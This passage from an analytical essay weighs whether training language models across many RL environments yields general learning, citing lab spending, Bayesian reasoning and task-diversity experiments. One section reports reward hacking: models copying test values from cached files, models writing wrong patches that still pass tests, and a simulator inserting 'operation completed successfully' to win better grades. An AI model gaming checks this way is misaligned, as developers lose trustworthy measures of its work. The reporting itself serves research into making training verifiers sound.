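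Optimists such as Amodei would also buy many environments, which is another reason to doubt the second premise. For them, making slides is part of the variety. Kourabi and Patel report that labs want more breadth and spending on photography, music and design has picked up. Any company choosing between two environments that add equally to variety would pick the one that also improves a product, whereas a lab interested only in variety might buy more strange games and obscure tools, and fewer copies of Salesforce.

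Labs also have products to sell now, whatever their researchers believe about the future. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue was $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. A small improvement in how well a model does office work could quickly earn back a few million dollars spent on training, even if a model that learns better made that training obsolete two years later.

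This growth also weakens one of Patel's supporting arguments. In December 2025 he wrote that labs' revenue was four orders of magnitude too low for models as capable as human knowledge workers, who earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. At August's rate the gap is between two and three orders of magnitude. Still, revenue doesn't show how models acquired the skills customers pay for. Patel also predicted that revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without full automation.

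The third premise is doubtful as well. Labs have private test results, so they know more than outsiders about how far current models generalize. But as Schulman pointed out, generalization has often surprised researchers. A purchase also doesn't necessarily reflect a company-wide forecast. Where separate teams buy what they need, as at Google DeepMind, each may just be trying to improve its own results.

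### How much purchases should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to see how much this evidence is worth. Suppose someone gives equal probability to two views. Under the first, *G*, the generalization gap persists however many environments developers add. Under the second, *V*, enough variety produces general competence. The evidence, *E*, is that labs buy many environments for office work. If such purchases have a 95% probability under *G* and an 80% probability under *V*, then

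$$P(G \mid E) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.5}{0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.80 \times 0.5} \approx 0.54$$

The purchases raise the probability of a lasting gap from 50% to only 54%. The numbers are invented, but any two probabilities that are close together would give a similar result. Patel in effect assumes that a lab which believed in *V* would hardly ever buy such environments. If the chance that such a lab would buy them is 10% instead of 80%, the probability of a lasting gap rises to 90%. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely an optimistic lab would be to buy them.

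News of more deals adds little evidence, because the same demand from the same few labs lies behind all of them. Ten independent pieces of evidence of this strength would raise the probability from 50% to about 85%, but ten funding announcements would raise it less.

A change in how much practice labs buy for each new application would be more informative. Suppose a model has trained on four accounting programs and its developer wants it to use a fifth. If skills transfer well, the fifth should need much less practice than the first. If they don't, it should need about as much. Again with invented probabilities and a starting belief of 50%:

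| Purchasing pattern | Probability if the gap persists | Probability if variety works | Resulting belief in a lasting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs buy many office environments | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Each similar application needs as much practice as the last | 60% | 15% | 80% |
| Each similar application needs less practice than the last | 10% | 40% | 20% |

OpenAI's hundreds of copied websites are consistent with both views. Skill on one shopping site may transfer badly to the next, or OpenAI may have wanted many different environments because variety helps. To tell which, outsiders would need to know how many tasks the hundredth site required compared with the tenth, and labs don't publish this. Falling orders would also be ambiguous, because Barber and Denain heard that labs are building more environments themselves, which reduces purchases without reducing how much models train in them.

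Their interviews do contain one hint about transfer. One interviewee thought demand for mathematics tasks might be shrinking, and a founder said such tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. This is some evidence of a gap, at least for mathematics. If buyers choose tasks partly based on how well they transfer, they expect other kinds of practice to transfer better.

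## The case that wide coverage is enough, and whether it can be built

Even if skills transfer poorly, developers could keep adding environments until models had trained on most of the work people pay for. Someone who takes this third view can accept much of what Patel says about the generalization gap, because a model doesn't need to generalize to a task it has already trained on.

Two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, made this argument on Patel's podcast in May 2025. Bricken said that white-collar work is so valuable, and data on it so easy to collect, that people should expect AI to automate it within five years. He thought this would hold even if progress stalled, models never acquired general intelligence, and developers had to "hand spoon every single task to the model". Douglas agreed that existing algorithms were enough, "provided you have enough of the right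 kinds of data". Both were describing the least they thought would happen, and neither expected progress to stall.

Douglas's condition about data is demanding. When Patel asked what he had in mind, Douglas talked about pretraining on "every screen in America". RL could then start from long tasks with a simple test of success, such as making money online. Recording a country's office work would be a much larger project than buying a few hundred copied websites.

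The economics favor them, though. In the hypothetical example, teaching a model to make slides cost $4.7 million. At that price, a trillion dollars would pay for about 213,000 skills, and a trillion dollars is a small fraction of what knowledge workers earn in a year.

Patel asked whether this would mean spending a decade working through sub-skills one by one. Douglas saw a trade-off between paying people to break a skill into steps and reward each one, and paying for more computing power so the model can keep trying until it succeeds. Bricken added that people need to be shown things too, since someone opening Photoshop for the first time would probably look for a video of another person using it. Patel answered that models surely get at least that much data on every task already.

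### One laboratory's slides

Patel's main reply is about work that no developer could prepare for. Patel describes a dinner with an AI researcher and a biologist who expected human-level AI to take a long time. Part of the biologist's job was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher said that classifying images is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that".

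Patel thinks the researcher was right about the task but missed the point about the job. Her laboratory prepares slides in its own way, so another laboratory would need another round of training, and so would the next small task in her week. Patel says people do a hundred things a day that depend on judgement and context, and these differ between workers and from day to day. He concludes that a fixed set of skills couldn't fully automate even one job.

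A simple inequality shows where advance training stops paying. If a skill costs *C* to teach, *n* workplaces use it, and it is worth *v* to each, teaching it makes sense when

$$n \times v > C$$

At $1,000 per workplace, a skill that costs $4.7 million to train needs about 4,700 users to break even. Making presentation slides easily has that many. Recognizing macrophages on one laboratory's microscope slides has a single user, so it wouldn't break even unless training became thousands of times cheaper.

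One counter-reply is that the developer needn't train on those slides, because the biologist could put a few dozen labelled images into the model's input and let it learn from them. Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes a stronger version, which he attributes to optimists. They argue that models may be a millionth as efficient as people at learning from examples in training, but developers only have to train them once, so what matters is how fast the model learns within a session. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, perhaps six months of experience could fit in the model's input.

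Patel objects that this takes too much memory. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, the working memory grows by about 320 kilobytes with each token. An hour of video is about a million tokens, which would take 320 gigabytes. Six months of 40-hour weeks would take about 330 terabytes for one worker. Written notes would need far less, and Patel says researchers have several working ideas for compressing this memory. He doubts that model design is the real obstacle. But anyone who makes this counter-reply concedes part of the coverage position, because the model is now handling the biologist's slides by learning something new.

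Another counter-reply is that coverage could automate much work without automating whole jobs. Patel accepts some of this. Answering Bricken on the Dwarkesh Podcast site in June 2025, he estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped then. Claude 4 Opus could already rewrite his transcripts, but he still hired a person because the model couldn't learn his preferences over time. Losing even a fifth of white-collar jobs would be an enormous change, so the two sides disagree less about the value of coverage than about how much of a typical job would still need a person.

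### Training only the AI researcher

Some people hope to train an automated AI researcher. A developer who could do this might not need training environments for most jobs, because later models could use whatever learning algorithm the researcher found to learn the other jobs as people do.

Patel finds this very implausible. He compares it to a business that loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. People have looked for such an algorithm for most of a century, and he doesn't see how a system that lacks a child's ability to learn would find it.

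However, discovering a good way to learn may not require already having one. Evolution produced human learning through blind trial and error. That took hundreds of millions of years, so the example supports this only if an automated researcher can run a great many trials. AI research is fairly well suited to that, because a model can change some training code, train a small network, measure the result and start again from the same copy.

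Decades of human failure are also weaker evidence than they were when Patel wrote this in December 2025. OpenAI had around 10,000 agents working at once in the group that found the final Navier–Stokes proof (Zarov, Course and colleagues, *Avalon-M1*, 2026). But a proof is much easier to check than a learning algorithm. An idea that helps a small network may do nothing for a large one, and testing it on a large one can occupy much of a lab's computers for weeks. Researchers would also need a trustworthy score for learning on the job, or the agents would optimize something else.

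### Work that a model can practise

Both versions of the coverage argument assume that developers can turn the relevant work into environments. RLVR needs a verifier, so it can't directly train a skill that no program can score. Patel argues that a second condition matters just as much. He starts with computer use, where a model clicks and types in ordinary applications. Models have improved at computer use more slowly than at coding, even though a program can easily check results such as whether an order went through.

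Patel's explanation is that computer use is less "grindable". Developers need to run many attempts in parallel, each from the same starting state. A thousand agents can work on one coding task because each gets its own copy of the repository. They can't all practise the same checkout on Amazon's live site, because the company would detect the bots and block them. Patel also cites other causes, including a shortage of good visual data in pretraining.

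Repetition matters so much because RL learns by comparing attempts. In GRPO, the model's attempts at a bug all start from the same code, so differences in reward come from what the model did. If eight agents started eight businesses in different cities, much of the difference in profit would come from luck. Success is also rare on hard tasks. A model that succeeds 2% of the time gets at least one success in a group of eight with probability

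$$1 - 0.98^8 \approx 0.15$$

and needs 50 attempts per success on average. For a bug, that is a modest amount of computing. For a business that takes five years to succeed or fail, it is 250 years of trading, in markets that keep changing.

| Work | Can a program score it? | Can many attempts start from the same state? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug that has good tests | Yes | Yes |
| Ordering an item on a live shopping site | Yes | No, but a copied site allows it |
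| Writing a novel | No | Yes |
| Running a cell-biology experiment | Often | Partly, and each attempt waits for cells to grow |
| Winning a court case or an election | Yes, after months or years | No |
| Giving a politician good advice | Rarely | No |

Douglas raised the point about cells in the May 2025 interview. He expected improvement to be slower in biology than in mathematics for this reason, but thought developers could run enough attempts in parallel in many other fields. He also said that a Nobel Prize might be easier for AI than a Pulitzer-winning novel, because scientific work contains more intermediate results that somebody can check.

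Patel expects copied applications to solve most of the problem for computer use. Building them takes a lot of labour today, but models that code well enough will do it, and rebuilding a complex application is also good training in coding. He sees no similar solution for elections, lawsuits or new companies. But his examples are unusual. He asks what environment could make a model as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson or as good at building a rocket company as Elon Musk. Filing expense reports or updating customer records is much more like the tasks in the top rows of the table. How far coverage could go depends on how much paid work is of this kind, which Patel doesn't estimate.

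### How little RL learns from long tasks

Coverage would have to include long tasks as well as many kinds of tasks. Amodei told Patel that a model trained on short inputs may do worse on long ones. Patel, who admits he may be reading too much into the remark, infers that skill at short tasks doesn't necessarily carry over to long ones.

Long tasks are an inefficient way to learn. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL gives a model between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does. Identifying the correct next token takes at most about 16 bits, but most tokens are partly predictable, so Ord estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits per token for most of training. As a rough check, he divides GPT-4's capacity, about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by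 its 10¹³ training tokens, and also gets 3.

He compares this with the single bit, at most, that a pass-or-fail attempt gives, and takes 10,000 tokens as a reasonable length for an attempt at a hard mathematics problem:

$$\frac{3\ \text{bits per token}}{1\ \text{bit per}\ 10{,}000\ \text{tokens}} = 30{,}000$$

He guesses that software tasks that take a person an hour or two use a million tokens per attempt, which makes the ratio about 3 million. A month-long project would give one bit per month.

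Ord has his own reservations about this estimate. It compares upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may not reach either. A verifier could give partial credit and so provide more than one bit. Whether a model succeeded at a task is also nearly always worth knowing, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment rarely is. Patel now thinks the small updates might be an advantage, because RL changes only what the outcome depends on and leaves the model's other knowledge alone.

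Ord still expects the gap to limit how broadly RL improves models. RL has long been good at producing narrow expertise. DeepMind's early Atari agents became superhuman at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. He suspects RL will make models very strong at whatever developers train them on and add little elsewhere. This would be a bigger problem for people who expect variety to produce general competence than for the coverage position, which only requires models to be good at what they practised. Covering long tasks would still take a great deal of computing power.

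Ord's companion paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates the compute required in a different way, by comparing OpenAI's published results for more RL with its results for longer reasoning at the time of use. Using 100 times as much compute for reasoning raised one mathematics score from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times as much for RL raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. If RL gains about half as much from each hundredfold increase, it needs two such increases, or 10,000 times as much compute, to match one hundredfold increase in reasoning.

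Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that this evidence is thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axis, and the slopes depend on a few points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study at a much smaller scale, an improved method gained more than twice as much as GRPO from the same proportional increase in compute. Doubling RL's slope in Ord's comparison would reduce the factor of 10,000 to 100. Epoch thinks better and more varied environments have probably already improved RL's returns since OpenAI's early reasoning models.

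Ord's two results also support each other less than they seem to. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to reach every score, its curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic chart but keep the same slope. The slope would be flatter only if RL became less efficient as training continued. Longer tasks could cause that, but the bit count for a single task length doesn't show it.

### Tests that reward wrong answers

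The supply of environments also depends on their quality. One problem is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what the developer intended. In Douglas's coding example, models that find the test values in cached files may write those values into their answers. A verifier can also reinforce the wrong behavior in a model that isn't cheating.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined successful attempts at coding tasks that other researchers had used to train a model by imitation. One task involved a registry of lexers, components that split source code into meaningful pieces. The accepted patch passed the tests but loaded only 400 of the 589 lexers, so the tests can't have checked properly for the other 189.

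Suppose RL used this verifier with eight attempts per task. Two attempts load every lexer, one broken patch loads only 400, and five fail the tests. The verifier gives all three passing attempts a reward of 1, so each gets an advantage of about +1.29. Training therefore reinforces the broken patch as strongly as the correct ones. If only the broken patch passed, it would get an advantage of +2.65, and the model would have no rewarded correct solution to learn from.

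Rajan ran 873 accepted patches that differed from the reference fix and compared their behaviour with it. A model reviewed the differences and judged 6.9% of the patches wrong, and three model reviews gave rates from 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled the cases. Rajan also asked models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests of 49 standard bug-fixing tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 produced passing patches that behaved differently from the reference on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%. An environment that works for one generation of models may therefore be too easy for the next to exploit.

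Automatic repair helps, but the repairs need checking. Rajan found that 61.9% of the new tests a model wrote to block these patches also rejected the correct fix. Running every new test on the correct fix catches this error, and with this check Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the training data. While training a model on 147 environments, Zarov and colleagues found other flaws that allowed reward hacking, including leaked reference answers and solutions that a model could recover from the environment itself.

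The damage from weak tests may be small in some settings. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks, using either about three tests per task or about 105. In 11.9% of the groups of programs with at least one pass under the weak tests, every passing program failed the stricter ones. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. Yet after 400 training steps, the two versions differed by 0.20 percentage points on held-out tasks. The model already made the same mistakes before this training, and training on the weak tests didn't make them more common. Zhang limits the finding to small models and short training. A larger model working for hours has more ways to find gaps in the verifier.

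### Environments that models build

Nobody could hand-build environments for most valuable work, especially if training requires anything like the 10,000 years of practice that Barnett and colleagues estimated. One alternative is to have models write environments as ordinary programs. *ScaleEnv* describes a system that designs tools and databases, tests that they work, and combines them into solvable tasks. *EnvScaler* (2026) presents a similar method that first builds the skeleton of an environment, then adds starting data, tasks and rules for checking the result.

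Writing the environment as a program makes some checks easy. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes AutoWebWorld, which defines a website as a finite state machine, a list of possible states and the actions that lead from one to another. The system can then work out every route to a goal and check whether the model followed one. The survey classes all these methods as adding scenarios within a shared type of environment, so thousands of generated programs may still provide little structural diversity.

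The other option is to have a model simulate the environment. When the agent issues a command, the model writes the output it predicts a real computer would return. The *EnvScaler* paper warns that such simulators produce false and contradictory output and don't reliably track the environment's state.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) trains a simulator to reduce these problems. The simulator learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines, code repositories and Android phones. A developer describes the starting state and can add instructions. For example, the simulator can imitate a machine with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, where a large installation downloads normally and then fails while unpacking.

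The larger version scored 58.7 out of 100 for how closely its predictions matched real environments, slightly above GPT-5.4's 58.3. It scored only 37.8 on search engines, and factual accuracy was its weakest area. There was also some reward hacking during training, when a second model graded the predictions and the simulator learned to include phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to get better grades. The Qwen Team responded by tying part of the reward to exact checks and tightening the grader's criteria.

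The simulator was still good enough to train agents. The Qwen Team generated 4,000 environments for OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant that was not in the simulator's training data. RL in these environments raised a 35-billion-parameter model's score from 65.4 to 69.7 on one test of real assistant work and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When a general-purpose Qwen model was the simulator instead, the first score rose by 1.3 points and the second didn't rise.

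Instructions mattered even more on two tests of multi-step tool use in real software:

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 32.4 | 21.5 |
| Simulator without detailed instructions | 31.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulator with detailed instructions | 36.1 | 33.8 |

The instructions specified when the simulator should return errors, withhold results or let part of a job fail. They also described the hidden state of each environment, so some of the improvement probably came from more accurate simulation, not only harder practice.

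To train a search agent, the Qwen Team invented 1,000 fictional worlds, so the agent had to look things up rather than answer from memory. The simulated search results deliberately left out part of the answer. Within the first 60 training steps, the agent reached 50.3% on a test of real web research, compared with 45.6% for an agent trained on a live search engine. It also learned to open more pages, while the other agent opened fewer because real search summaries often contained what it needed.

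A simulator makes almost any computer task repeatable, since it can start a thousand copies from the same description. The task still needs a verifier, and the simulator's output depends on the description it is given. The Qwen Team found that training helped less when the description of the starting state lacked detail. Someone simulating the biologist's work would first have to describe how her laboratory prepares its slides. For an election or a new company, even the people involved may not know how voters or customers will react until they try something.

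## Why training on many tasks could produce a general learner

A model has to learn on the job whatever developers can't simulate in advance. Amodei and the founders of Mechanize expect training in enough environments to produce the ability to learn this way. One reason they could be right is that a network has limited capacity. Storing a separate solution for each environment uses more of that capacity as environments are added, while using one procedure that works in all of them does not.

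### Eight buttons

Suppose an agent has to open a door in each of *M* buildings. Each door has eight buttons, exactly one of which opens it, and the right button varies from building to building. The agent could store a table of answers. If it takes 17 bits to identify a building and three to pick out one button in eight, the table takes 20*M* bits. Or the agent could store a procedure for pressing the buttons in turn until the door opens. If the procedure takes 2,000 bits, it is smaller than the table when there are more than 100 buildings.

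That alone doesn't mean training will produce the procedure. The table opens a familiar door with one press, while the procedure needs 4.5 presses on average. Suppose training minimizes the number of presses plus a price λ for every bit stored. The table then costs 1 + 20λ*M* and the procedure costs 4.5 + 2,000λ, so the procedure wins when

$$M > 100 + \frac{0.175}{\lambda}$$

The switch happens at 275 buildings when the storage penalty is 0.001 per bit, and at 1,850 when it is 0.0001. Without a penalty it never happens, because the table is always better on doors the agent has practised.

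Real training has no explicit penalty per bit. But networks have limited capacity, developers often penalize large weights, and gradient descent may reach simple solutions more easily than complicated ones. Each of these could have a similar effect. The example also suggests that a larger network would need more environments before it switched, because it would have more spare capacity.

### Regression problems

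Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran what is probably the cleanest test of this idea. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict numbers. In each task, a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**, determines how an input **x** produces an output:

$$y = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \text{noise}$$

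Raventós and colleagues drew *M* values of **w** at random from a normal distribution, each defining a task. They trained a transformer from scratch on those tasks alone, then tested it on new values of **w**. The transformer receives up to 16 inputs with their outputs and predicts each output from the examples before it.

The advantage of this set-up is that mathematics gives the best possible predictor in both cases. If the *M* training tasks are the only ones that exist, the best estimate of **w** is a weighted average of the stored values:

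$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,\mathbf{w}^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j}\big(y_j-\mathbf{w}^{(i)}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j\big)^2\Big)$$

The sum over *j* covers the examples seen so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A stored task gets more weight the better it fits the examples. If instead any **w** from the normal distribution is possible, the best estimate is ridge regression, a standard statistical method:

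$$\hat{\mathbf{w}} = (X^{\top}X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^{\top}\mathbf{y}$$

Here *X* holds the inputs seen so far, **y** holds their outputs and *I* is the identity matrix. Nothing in this formula refers to the training tasks.

The two predictors behave very differently when each task has a single hidden number, its slope. Suppose the training tasks had only the slopes 1 and 3, the noise variance is 0.25, and a new task has slope 5. After one example, with *x* = 1 and *y* = 5, the stored-task predictor puts almost all its weight on slope 3, and further examples can't raise its estimate above 3. Ridge regression estimates 4.0 after one such example and 4.88 after ten.

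With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the stored-task predictor, so it did very well on the tasks it had practised and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions shifted towards ridge regression. To find a threshold, Raventós and colleagues trained the transformer on more examples of the same tasks. This moved it towards the stored-task predictor when there were fewer than about 16,000 tasks, and towards ridge regression when there were more than about 33,000. Above 33,000, it also solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression does. With 33,000 tasks, a standard training run of 128 million sequences showed it each task about 3,900 times.

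This is a problem for Sutton's argument that nothing in gradient descent favours solutions that also work on new problems. Above the threshold, the transformer could have lowered its training error by copying the stored-task predictor more closely, but more training moved it further away. To check whether it had trained too briefly to memorize the tasks, Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller transformer four times as long, and its threshold didn't change. They suspect that some implicit bias in training is responsible but don't identify it.

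Two other results are consistent with the storage explanation. Penalizing large weights lowered the threshold, although it also made the predictions worse. Enlarging a small transformer raised the threshold, but widening a larger one had no effect on it.

For developers, the finding about extra practice matters most, because more attempts at the same bugs could make a model more specialized if it has seen too few kinds of task, and more general if it has seen enough. However, the finding comes from networks trained from scratch on supervised prediction. With RL on a pretrained language model, the threshold may be in a different place or may not be sharp.

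### Recognizing a task and learning a new one

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) found a similar change with images in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They made each task from a standard set of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels in a new way and shuffling the labels. A transformer saw a series of scrambled digits with their labels and had to label the next one. When trained on few tasks, it memorized them and gained nothing from the examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to recognize which training task it was doing, so it improved with examples only on those tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it also improved with examples on new scramblings.

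The middle stage means that an agent's improvement during a session is ambiguous. A model that improves after ten minutes with an accounting program may be learning the program, or it may have worked out which of the programs it trained on this one resembles.

Kirsch and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier that saw one image at a time and so couldn't learn from examples in its input. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size, as one would expect if it were memorizing them, and it never generalized to new tasks.

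After 99 examples, their transformer correctly labelled 73.7% of newly scrambled digits and 62.2% of scrambled pictures of clothing, although it had never trained on clothing. On photographs of animals and vehicles it scored 19.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. Training a network on the same 99 photographs by ordinary gradient descent gave only 14.8%, so the transformer's low score is partly due to how hard the photographs are. An older type of network with a smaller working memory reached 25.4% on the digits after the same training as the transformer, so training on varied tasks wasn't enough by itself.

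### How many tasks are enough

In the regression experiments, the number of tasks a model needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. A model needed roughly 16,000 tasks for problems with 8 hidden numbers, 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32, or about 2,000 per hidden number, while the number of possible tasks grew exponentially. If the number of tasks needed grew that fast, no developer could ever build enough environments.

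Later theory supports the slow growth in the number of tasks required but gives very different totals. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) builds on work by Lu and colleagues, who analysed a simplified transformer and found that it switches from memorizing to generalizing when the number of training tasks equals the number of hidden values in each task. The newer paper finds the same threshold when the training tasks share a structure, whatever tasks the test uses. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), which uses ten-dimensional problems, error on new tasks rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100. These totals are far below the thousands per dimension that Raventós and colleagues needed, so the theory is more reliable on how the requirement grows than on its size.

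The number of tasks also doesn't measure how different they are. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represents each regression task as a point on a sphere, trains transformers only on tasks within a certain angle of one pole, and tests them on tasks near the opposite pole. The transformers solved the test tasks once the training region extended about 120 degrees from its pole, whatever the dimension. That region covers three quarters of an ordinary sphere's surface, and more in higher dimensions. So the transformers solved tasks from an unseen region only after training had covered most of the space.

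There is no agreed number of dimensions along which office work varies, so it is hard to estimate how many environments would be needed. A thousand shopping sites might differ in only a few ways that matter and leave most of the space of possible tasks uncovered.

### Game levels

In 2018, researchers normally tested a game-playing agent on the same levels it had trained on. For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far end. A program generates the levels, so the team could train agents on anything from 100 levels to an unlimited number and then test them on new ones. They did the same with randomly generated mazes.

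| Training levels | CoinRun, practised levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, practised levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% | 92.1% | 68.1% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 99.2% | 87.5% |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6% | 97.7% |
| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1% | 99.1% |

The gap in CoinRun nearly closed by 16,000 levels, while the mazes took more than 64,000, even though a maze looks simpler. A smaller network's success rate on its CoinRun training levels fell from 99% to 89% as the number of levels rose to 16,000, as you would expect if it was running out of capacity to memorize them.

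One game might be unusual, so Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) added 15 more, called Procgen, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Agents needed to practise on up to 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on practised ones. In many of the games, agents that practised on more levels also did better on those levels, presumably because skill from one level helped on another. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, as older game benchmarks in effect did. These agents appeared to make progress through the early levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

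Larger networks generalized better in Procgen, which seems to conflict with the idea that spare capacity leads to memorizing. The larger networks may have been better at finding the general skill, since the smallest network hardly learned anything.

Each Procgen agent was trained and tested on a single game, so these experiments measured only transfer to held-out tasks, the shortest of the three distances. Even that transfer required training on thousands of levels.

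### From new levels to new games

DeepMind tried to go further with XLand, a simulated 3D world of coloured blocks, balls and ramps. The company's announcement, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), contrasts XLand with AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go but had to train separately on each. In XLand, a program generates the landscape and the goals, which combine simple conditions such as holding a purple ball while another player is out of sight. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the final agent trained on about 700,000 games. The researchers tested it on 11,746 tasks that combined held-out landscapes and games with various opponents, and on 42 hand-designed tasks, including hide and seek and capture the flag.

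The agent earned some reward on every generated test task that a person could have solved. This is easy to achieve, because a single moment of success in a two-minute game counts. On a selection of the hand-designed tasks, the agent earned about 39% of a generous upper limit on reward. Half an hour of further training on each task raised this to 77%, while an agent trained from scratch for the same half hour usually earned no reward.

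The agent learned to put down a slab as a ramp to a platform it couldn't otherwise reach, although every platform in training had been accessible. But it walked into a chasm and got stuck, apparently because every place in training had a way out. It also failed when it needed several ramps.

Task variety wasn't enough here either. Stooke and colleagues used a program to keep choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent, and removing this selection in later training cut performance by about 65%.

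In the 2021 version, games differed in their goals and landscapes, but objects behaved the same way in all of them. Zhang and colleagues, who distinguish task scaling from environment scaling, would class most of this variety as task scaling. DeepMind's next project, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), also varied the rules. It added hidden ones to XLand, for example that a yellow ball and a black cube turn into something else when they meet. The new agent, AdA, got several tries at each task and kept its memory between them, so it could experiment and then use what it had found.

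The DeepMind team tested AdA on 1,000 new generated tasks, and it improved with repeated tries on more than 80% of them without any change to its weights. On 30 hand-designed tasks it improved about as quickly as human players, although some players complained of lag. It could not solve Spacer Tool, a task in which one object has to push another, which rarely happens in XLand.

The team also compared a pool of 200 million tasks with one of 25 billion. Agents that practised on the larger pool did better on new tasks, and the larger of two networks gained more. The team attributes this to large networks overfitting small pools more easily, as the eight-button example would predict. The larger pool had 12.5 times as many landscapes and ten times as many games, so we can't tell from this comparison which kind of variety helped.

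*Kinetix*, by Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) at Oxford, addresses another limitation of XLand, that every agent has the same body. A program builds tens of millions of two-dimensional machines from shapes, joints, motors and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one while avoiding red ones, but the agent may control a car in one task and a walking robot in the next. The researchers also designed 74 levels by hand and held them out of training.

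After five billion steps of training, the agent solved most of the small held-out levels on its first attempt and some of the medium ones. On large levels it improved slowly and unevenly. In one large level, a car must first reverse away from the goal to gain enough speed for a jump. An agent trained only on this level failed for a billion steps, but the general agent already succeeded about 5% of the time and became reliable after a little extra practice. Matthews and colleagues say that such cases occurred in only two of the 74 levels.

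A method of choosing training tasks that had helped AdA was no better than random choice in Kinetix. Choosing tasks by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's success rate on a task, worked much better. This quantity is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails, which are also the cases in which an agent trained with GRPO learns nothing.

### Inside the family and outside it

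The main objection to this evidence is that the learned procedure may be general only within the family of tasks that produced the training set. An agent that has learned to press eight buttons in turn can open any door that works that way, but not one that needs two buttons pressed at once. The regression transformers were tested on new values of **w**, but every problem was still linear. Matthews and colleagues point out that the training generator could in principle have produced their held-out levels. AdA and the earlier XLand agent both failed in situations that were rare or impossible in training. If environments for language models work the same way, training on thousands of coding tasks and copied office applications may produce a model that learns new applications quickly but still can't do a job that requires something else.

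Another limitation of typical RL environments is that they don't reward a language model for learning from its earlier attempts at a task. When it makes eight attempts to fix a bug, none of them can draw on the others. AdA, by contrast, remembered its earlier attempts, so training rewarded it for learning from them. Training does reward a language model for exploring within an attempt, which may last 200 turns, but that is much shorter than the months an employee spends learning a job.

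Optimists can answer that a procedure learned on one family of tasks often works somewhat beyond it. Kirsch and colleagues' transformer trained on digits and also worked on clothing, and the XLand agent built a ramp, which it had never needed to do before. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves for a simplified model that diverse training can lead to success on tasks that had zero probability of appearing in training, and finds the same effect in transformers similar to GPT-2. Language models also start with procedures they learned from an enormous range of text, so RL may need far fewer environments to strengthen a general procedure in them than to produce one in a new network.

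A better reply is that developers decide how wide the family of tasks is. The XLand agent fell into the chasm because its training contained no chasms, and developers can easily add some. They can also get more variety by combining environments they already have. *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) reports that RL on combinations of 50 reasoning environments raised a small language model's average score to 50.8, slightly above the 50.4 from training on 300 separate environments. Developers could even train models directly to learn on the job, using long tasks with hidden rules and simulated colleagues who correct mistakes.

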